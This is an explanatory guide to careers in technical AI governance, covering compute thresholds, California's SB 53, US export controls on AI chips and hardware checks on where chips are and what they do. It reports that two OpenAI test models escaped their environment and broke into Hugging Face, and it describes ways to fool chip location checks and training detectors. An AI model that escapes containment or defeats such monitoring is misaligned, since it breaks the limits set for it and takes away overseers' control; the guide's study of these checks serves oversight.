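# Careers in technical AI governance: the work that joins engineering and policy

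## What technical AI governance is and what the jobs have in common

Technical AI governance is the part of making rules for artificial intelligence that needs engineers, computer scientists or statisticians. They work out what a rule should measure and whether anyone can check it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California already had a safety law for the most advanced models, SB 53, but the break-in did not trigger any of its disclosure requirements, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

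Officials and companies have since explained the gap in different ways. The state said that the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Each explanation calls for a different fix. Lowering the computation threshold does little if the law's duties start only when a company releases a model. Even if the law covered unreleased models, it would miss incidents like this one if the definition of a reportable incident stayed too narrow. Both companies have a commercial interest in which fix the state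 picks, so someone without such an interest has to be able to tell which explanation is right.

### The definition

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. "AI governance" refers to the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. A lawyer who drafts the penalties in an AI law is therefore doing governance, but not the technical kind. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing technical work, but it is AI safety research, which aims to improve the system itself.

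The boundary with safety research is blurry because it depends on what the work is for. The paper counts making a model hard to modify for malicious ends as technical AI governance, even though it looks like safety engineering, because such a method gives policymakers another option for preventing misuse.

According to the paper, technical work has three functions in governance. It can identify where a rule is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can predict the risk from deepfakes and warn a government early. It can inform a choice between rules, such as registration and disclosure, when the better option may depend on technical details that a minister does not know. It can also enhance the options by making a previously unenforceable rule enforceable. If researchers find a reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings, independent auditors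 can examine far more models.

### The concepts the work relies on

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes two stages of training for language models. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns, among other things, to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Running the finished model on a task is called inference.

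Training and use both require compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built or used mainly for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

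Lawmakers have used that number to set compute thresholds, above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same figure. Such thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and small companies and hobbyists fall below them. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家, Anthropic has since June proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ and expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

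The same disclosure worried people who work on international agreements. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that many proposed treaties rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, which would miss strong models if they need less compute than expected. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may still be above the threshold. Even so, a threshold that looked generous in 2023 was a poor guide by 2026.

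An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Red-teaming is a common form in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An export control is a government's ban or licence requirement on selling certain goods abroad. The controls on AI chips show why technical details matter, because chip makers have redesigned products to fall just under the limit.

### Six capacities and four targets

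Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues arrange the field's open problems in a grid. It lists six capacities down the side, or things that people who govern AI need to be able to do, and four targets they may want to act on across the top: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (use in the real world). The jobs in the last column below are a rough match and are not part of the paper's scheme.

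| Capacity | What it allows | Example | Typical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what an AI system can do and what harm it may cause | Checking whether test questions leaked into a model's training data and inflated its score | Model tester |
| Access | Letting outsiders study a system without exposing private data | Letting a university team analyse a company's dataset without taking a copy | Research engineer |
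| Verification | Confirming a claim about how a system is built, run or owned | Confirming that an exported AI chip is in the country its buyer named | Hardware engineer or cryptographer |
| Security | Protecting a system from theft and tampering | Stopping an intruder from copying a model's weights | Security engineer |
| Operationalization | Turning a legal aim into concrete steps | Spelling out which tests satisfy a duty to evaluate a model | Standards writer or regulator's technical officer |
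| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Predicting how many models will cross a compute threshold next year | Trend analyst |

Each of the first four capacities takes a different form for each target. For example, verifying data means showing what went into a training set, while verifying compute may mean locating a chip. Verifying a model means proving that it has the properties its developer claims, and verifying deployment includes telling whether a picture came from an AI system. The other two capacities, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, span all four targets. No single discipline covers the field. The paper directs cryptographers to problems in four of the six capacities and statisticians to problems in two.

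The paper acknowledges that some of these capacities conflict. For example, giving researchers wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. The paper also calls many of the tools hypothetical and does not promise that anyone can build them, so a filled cell in the grid is a research question and may not yet be a job.

### Who has the power to do what

The quickest way to tell apart the institutions that employ these people is by what happens to a company that ignores them. A regulator can impose legal consequences. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department administers export controls. A testing institute examines models and reports its findings to governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has no power to regulate. The Commerce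 Department also has a testing centre, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026.

A standards body publishes agreed technical methods. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but a law can give them legal force. In the EU, for example, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law which that standard supports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which produces standards and benchmarks, belongs in this group. A think tank is a research organisation that can only persuade, by publishing reports and briefing officials. Private auditors such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, check companies from outside, either by agreement or because a law requires it.

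### From a forum post to a career

The idea of this work as a career is recent. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post on a forum for people trying to do the most good with their careers and money, addressed readers who thought they had to choose between technical research on AI safety and non-technical work on policy. Its author described a further option, technical work that helps mainly by making governance succeed, and passed on one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people were doing it with a focus on very large-scale risks. (Many more did similar work for other reasons.)

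Most of the post concerned things that did not exist yet. It described devices on chips that would count computations, software that would find secret data centres in satellite images, and equipment that would detect hidden chips by their heat. It compared these to the wide range of equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on to check that countries keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The post also listed information security, forecasting, technical standards, grantmaking and advice to policymakers. Model evaluation was missing, or at least under-emphasised, until a later update added it. Under forecasting, the post raised the question of how many FLOP a regulator should treat as highly risky, which is now a difficulty for SB 53.

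By 2026 the career had employers: auditors, think tanks, other nonprofits, AI companies and governments, according to *Technical governance*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Where the 2022 post told readers to cold-email researchers, the review directs them to a job board and fellowships. It also describes people with quantitative backgrounds as "badly undersupplied" in policy work. That claim calls for some caution, because 80,000 Hours exists to recommend careers and its main funder also gives grants for work on AI risk.

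### One law, stage by stage

80,000 Hours describes how a policy moves from idea to feasibility check to implementation, and SB 53 has now gone through all three stages. The idea came from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, an expert report commissioned by the state. The report's principle was "trust but verify". Because companies hold most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to check it. Producing such ideas is typical work for academics and think-tank researchers.

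The next stage, the feasibility check, is the most technical. Someone has to find out whether the state could enforce the rule, whether outsiders could test the safeguards, and whether the definitions work. For SB 53, a trend analyst could have estimated how long 10²⁶ operations would remain a sensible threshold. A model tester could have checked the draft against difficult cases, such as a model that escapes before its release. Legislative advisers then use the answers to revise the text, which politics also shapes. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one, and Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks the governor should have signed the original. The gap that appeared in July was therefore partly a political choice, so better engineers might not have closed it.

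After a law passes, the open questions are about how to administer it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists some that California still has to settle: which companies the law covers, how detailed their published safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Technical staff inside a regulator or state agency do this work. It matters outside California too, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and states that copy a law also copy its weak definitions.

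Enforcement is the last stage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, as CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Litigating a claim like that requires people who can reconstruct what the models did and say which precautions a competent developer would have taken.

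### The skills in common

All of these jobs require enough technical knowledge to find the flaw in a rule. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, gives examples. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols. The paper identifies questions that the law leaves open, including how to measure whether an evaluation was thorough and what access outside testers need. It does the same for the American reporting rule, where one question is which computation counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold. If reinforcement learning didn't count, a developer could do more of its training that way and stay under the threshold.

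These jobs often require only modest technical depth. 80,000 Hours reports that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, and that experts it interviewed put great weight on being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations. Most decision-makers are intelligent generalists. A senator's aide needs to know that a compute threshold sorts models by how much computation went into them, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous they are, but doesn't need to know how to calculate FLOP. Some people who take these jobs are disappointed to spend more time writing and talking about technology than building it.

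In the comments under the 2022 post, a software engineer who had moved into policy argued that it made another basic omission by proposing tools without saying who would use them. Whoever controls a tool for monitoring computation can use it for their own ends. The commenter warned that technical people can end up serving other people's aims, so they should ask who will use anything they build, and how. The post's author agreed that these considerations mattered, and explained that the post was meant for technical people who presumably had little interest in governance issues.

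The later taxonomy by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues allows a better but still partial reply. They tie every tool to a governance purpose, and they acknowledge that hardware built to reveal the training of the largest models could also be used to spy on people who use chips legitimately. But their grid sorts problems by capacity and target, not by who uses the tool, so a method for classifying what a chip is doing sits in the same cell whether a treaty inspector or a secret police force runs it. Laws and institutions have to settle who may use a tool and under what limits.

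Reuel, Soder and colleagues also warn that a government that relies on technical specialists may come to think like the industry it regulates. Industry shapes much of AI research, and people move between industry and government. Since working on the report *Trust but Verify*, for example, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI.

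## Drawing and enforcing export rules for AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), models trained on such chips can improve the design of weapons and speed up military planning. Exporters need a numerical threshold to determine which chips the rule covers. Compute and semiconductor specialists help to set that threshold. They also work out how chip makers will respond, where the chips go after the sale, and when the threshold has to change.

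### Choosing what to measure

The property has to be one that an exporter can look up and an official can check. The Bureau settled on peak arithmetic speed. Speed alone would not do, because a chip typically performs about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long, and a manufacturer could advertise whichever figure suited it. The Bureau therefore multiplies speed by length. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is:

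TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits, the speed doubles to 624 trillion operations a second, but the TPP is the same because the bit length halves.

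Data sheets can mislead anyone who calculates TPP in a hurry. The headline 16-bit figure for Nvidia's H200 is 1,979 trillion operations a second, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that skips some of the zeros in the data. Excluding sparsity, as the rule requires, halves the figure and gives a TPP of about 15,800 instead of almost 31,700. The Bureau of Industry and Security added much of this precision to the 2023 rule after exporters complained that the first version allowed several ways of counting.

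TPP doesn't account for memory speed. When a language model answers a question, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so a chip with modest TPP and fast memory can still run models very well.

### Setting the line and predicting the way round it

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set the threshold at 4,800, just below the A100. As ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains, the controls covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included this second condition because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and slow links delay all of them.

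The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers with the same arithmetic performance but links that ran at 400, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then slowed the links on its next generation of chips too. The resulting H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia could also sell it without a licence.

A specialist reading the draft rule could have predicted that manufacturers would slow the links between chips. When a rule applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a manufacturer can avoid it by failing either one, and will choose the one that matters least to its customers. Good software can partly make up for slower links, whereas slower arithmetic makes the whole chip worse.

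The 2023 rule dropped the link test, as the National Law Review reported, and kept the TPP threshold of 4,800. With that threshold alone, customers could have found another workaround, buying more small chips that each fell below it. So the Bureau added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of modern chips. The strictest controls now applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

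Dividing an A100 into smaller hypothetical chips shows what the density threshold adds. The whole chip measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. A chip one-third the size would have the same density and a TPP of 1,664, and would still need a licence. A chip one-quarter the size would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need one, but the buyer would have to link four of them to replace one A100. The rule therefore makes this workaround more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

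The Bureau also created a milder tier below the strictest one, for which an exporter could notify the government and wait 25 days for an objection. This tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, about one per cent under the 2,400 threshold. Its chip measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

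| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 has less than half the A100's arithmetic speed but about twice its memory speed, which makes it weak for training but strong for running finished models. Nvidia had found that memory speed was not part of the export-control formula. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in AI chips.

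### The rules in December 2026

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on particular chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July it said that it would grant the licences.

The H200 followed in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters still need a licence, but officials review applications case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The test had not previously included memory. Officials can also set limits to fit particular products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

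The exporter's shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to American customers, and they may not delay American orders. The volume cap works against special editions like the H20, because a chip sold only in China has no American shipments and therefore a cap of zero. An independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm the chips' specifications for every shipment, though it may test only a sample. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

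Remote use was the largest gap left. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, according to 80,000 Hours. The vote alone did not change the law, but the Bureau issued a rule in November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule applies to the chips themselves, and an exporter needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000.

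That is about 760 chips of the H100 or H200 class. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using 2.79 million chip-hours in total. A cluster of that size has a TPP of about 32 million, so renting one out abroad would now require a licence. But 750 chips could do the same work in about five months without passing the threshold. The threshold would slow down a company repeating DeepSeek's run, and it would constrain anyone training a far larger model much more.

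The workarounds have moved from chip design to the layout of data centres. The rule adds together sites that share work over a network, so operators need to know when two buildings count as one. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster published advice that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration had refused to enforce that scheme since May 2025. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way to check their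 location.

### Finding the chips after the sale

Enforcing a licence rule depends on knowing where the chips are. Analysts usually start by estimating how many chips the foundries (the factories that make them) produced and how many passed through packaging. They then compare the totals with what the sellers report by region and what known data centres could hold. Any chips left unaccounted for are worth investigating. Analysts can also check a buyer's claims against the power supply at its site. For example, 10,000 H100s in standard servers draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, so an order of that size for a site with a 3-megawatt connection would need an explanation.

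Estimates of smuggling remain very rough. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide for an official to tell whether smuggling is a minor source of China's AI chips or the main one.

In late 2026, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed was under investigation for possible export violations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one of its associates helped to broker $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. A headline on the same page as The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the resulting sales to China at more than $7 billion. These are allegations,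 and neither figure measures smuggling as a whole, but they show that a single intermediary could matter a great deal. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Better evidence would also improve the rules. The Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on the five countries because it sees an elevated risk that buyers there will pass chips on. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The rule also does not show how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing controls would have solved. An analyst who could supply that evidence would do some of the most useful work in the field.

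### The posts

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the obvious employer, but it is small for what it does. In fiscal 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million, fewer than 600 staff to cover all controlled exports, and roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad to check on buyers. The deals attributed to Megaspeed's associate are worth more than sixty times the bureau's budget.

The Bureau's technical staff classify products, review licence applications and rewrite the rules. Much of this work is patient reading. For the 2023 rule, they answered 43 public submissions on 78 topics. One complaint was that only a small group of people with expertise in both export law and semiconductors could understand the previous version. The Bureau disagreed but still simplified the calculations. Its staff also consult committees of industry experts, and worked with them to revise the chip parameters after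 2022. People in this job therefore have to take technical advice from companies that would prefer different limits.

A job at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not guarantee a say in policy. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A specialist who would rather set rules than apply them may find that the decisions are made elsewhere in Washington. 80,000 Hours notes that some government posts require American citizenship, and some require a security clearance that takes a long time to get.

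Think-tank analysts write for the people who make those decisions, and they have to be quick. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) on 18 November, three days after the Bureau announced the rule and a day before it took effect. Kevin Kurland was previously a senior enforcement official at the Bureau, a background that is hard to get from reading. The 80,000 Hours career review *AI hardware* lists three more Washington employers: the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and RAND. The work there includes interviewing engineers, writing short briefs and mapping how chips get from the foundry to the data centre. People with hardware training can enter through a fellowship or as a research assistant, and an experienced engineer can sometimes move straight into a senior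 post.

The largest group of employers may be the companies that have to comply. A compliance engineer at a chip designer calculates a product's TPP and density early enough to change the design. The same skill produced the A800 and the H20. Compliance staff at a foundry have to determine whether a customer's design is really an AI chip. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security set out the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make. They must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule left them fewer ways to do so. Cloud companies need people who can trace a customer to its ultimate parent and work out how much computing power it can access.

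The H200 rule also created work at independent testing laboratories. These laboratories must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale, and their engineers must be able to confirm a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The market is probably not large yet, since the Bureau expected the policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

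Each kind of hardware experience helps with a different part of this work. Chip architects can tell which specification a company could cut without losing its customers. People from fabrication and packaging understand die area and can judge whether a foundry's customer is telling the truth. Networking engineers would have been best placed to spot the A800, and can now judge whether two data centres work as one. Experience running a data centre helps with rented computing power and with spotting orders that don't match the building. 80,000 Hours adds hardware security and cryptography, which matter most for checks built into the chip. It warns that the most useful expertise takes some years of study or work with hardware. People in industry usually start with a computer engineering degree.

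### Whether the controls work

Critics can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a model competitive with leading American ones two years into the controls, using chips that Nvidia had altered to satisfy the rules. Critics also argue that the controls help Chinese chip makers by giving them a protected market. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's version of that argument, and the Bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

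The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence against export controls in general than it looks. DeepSeek's H800s were legal to sell under the 2022 rule, so the case shows the effects of a badly drawn rule and leaves open what a well-drawn one would have done. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The smuggling is also evidence that the controls limit China's access to chips, since Chinese buyers would have little reason to use intermediaries and rented data centres abroad if they could get equally good chips at home.

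Neither side can show what China would have built without the controls. The most defensible reading is that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without stopping them from building strong models. Whether that delay is worth the lost sales depends on how the United States uses the time, which is a question chip specialists can't answer. The delay may also shrink. If developers keep getting more out of each operation, as Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests, a fixed TPP threshold will constrain them less each year.

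For someone considering a career in this specialty, the policy's instability matters more than the dispute over its effects. The US government decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after publishing it, and it blocked and then re-permitted exports of the H20 chip within a single year. An analyst whose expertise was the text of either policy would have had to start again. But loosening the rules also took technical work, because someone had to specify the H200 policy's two performance limits, volume cap and testing regime.

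The number of people the field needs is uncertain. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours counted about 10 to 20 full-time equivalents working on computing power and governance with a focus on existential risk, excluding those who forecast hardware trends. Researchers told the organisation that the need for hardware experts was strong but might not last five years, and that it was unclear whether the field needed many more of them or only a few. In its newer review of technical governance, the organisation expects many hardware-focused regulatory posts in the next few years, but the Bureau's budget depends on Congress.

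Engineering is safer to specialize in than regulation. Someone who has designed accelerators or run a large cluster can return to industry, usually for more money, if the US government loses interest in export controls. They can also learn the regulations in a few months, while an expert on the regulations would find it much harder to learn the engineering. But, as 80,000 Hours also points out, people who join a chip company for a few years of experience may find the salary hard to give up.

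## Designing ways to verify what AI hardware is doing

Export officials mostly need to know where a chip is. Anyone who enforces a limit on training would also need to know what the chip is doing and how many other chips it is working with. A data-centre operator can report this, but it may have reasons to lie. Verification researchers design checks that would detect a false report, ideally without revealing the operator's models or its customers' data. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools that would depend on such checks.

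### The letter from company employees

On 28 July, days after news of the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

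The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The named signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. In a tally quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 546 signatories came from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (roughly 2 per cent). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

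A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies therefore want a neutral party to confirm that everyone is slowing down at the same time. But the letter named no agency, budget or number of jobs, so it is better evidence that people in the industry want this work done than that anyone will pay for it.

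### Turning a rule into a testable claim

An engineer cannot yet check whether a company is "pacing" its work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples of claims that are closer to testable: that certain chips serve a model to users and never train one, that the model on those chips passed agreed evaluations, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

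After settling on the claim, the researcher lists what an outsider could observe, such as how fast a chip replies to a message, how much current it draws or what data leave the building. The researcher then designs the check, tries to defeat it, builds a prototype and estimates the cost. Location checks illustrate this process well because they are simple and researchers have already completed most of these steps for them.

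### Where a chip is

Suppose we want to verify that a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur is still there. A trusted server nearby, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer, and the key identifies the chip.

The landmark measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would rule out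 Hainan. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. A rule based on this check therefore has to make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply.

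The known attacks mostly exploit shortcuts in the design. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that unusually fast private lines could make a chip seem to be somewhere else if the verifier has drawn a smaller circle by assuming ordinary internet speeds. A verifier who relies only on the speed of light avoids this problem but has to accept a larger circle. An attacker could also take over a landmark, or extract a chip's key and answer from another place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a registry that ties each chip to a site, and more landmarks near places where buyers are likely to divert chips.

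Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. None of these systems can check a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip must be installed and online.

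Some rented chips give users no cryptographic key to check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying these chips by the pattern of tiny delays inside them. In a test with 167 landmarks, the method placed an older Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 kilometres. The method is meant for cooperative owners, since network timing alone is still vulnerable to relays.

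Electronic checks are attractive partly because people can fake a physical inspection. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that needs no new electronics, in which officials pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy. This would add little to a data centre's normal work. One American supercomputing centre, for example, already replaces about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs a year because of faults.

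### What a chip can report about itself

The location check uses a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or around an AI chip that reports on or limits how people use the chip. Two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published early studies of these mechanisms in January 2024.

The most mature example is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report about its own state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on the H100. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacturing. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware with a valid signature, then issues a report that a separate processor can check. This proves that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. According to the same paper, attestation is better suited to checking a single chip than a full training run, which may involve tens of thousands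 of chips.

A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to confirm that nobody tampered with a chip during design or production. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a very capable adversary. Attestation therefore suits American export controls, where the verifier trusts Nvidia, much better than a treaty with China.

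*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, and letting the parties update the rules it applies. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the operator declared, or block work that breaks the rules. It could also measure its own location and disclose only that it is in a permitted area. This design could prove more than any other, but it is the furthest from use. Building it would require chip designers, experts in tamper resistance and people who can prove mathematically that a circuit meets its specification, and manufacturers would then have to put it into new products.

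### Telling training from serving

Enforcing a rule that limits training but not ordinary use requires a way to tell them apart. Both involve processing data, but a chip that is training a model also repeatedly works out how to correct the model and updates its weights. The weight update depends mostly on memory speed, so it shows up as a short, quiet interval in the power supply.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature, to tell training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of GPU. They then spent five rounds trying to fool their software with 20 families of disguise, and detection fell to about 43 per cent in the hardest case. A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones.

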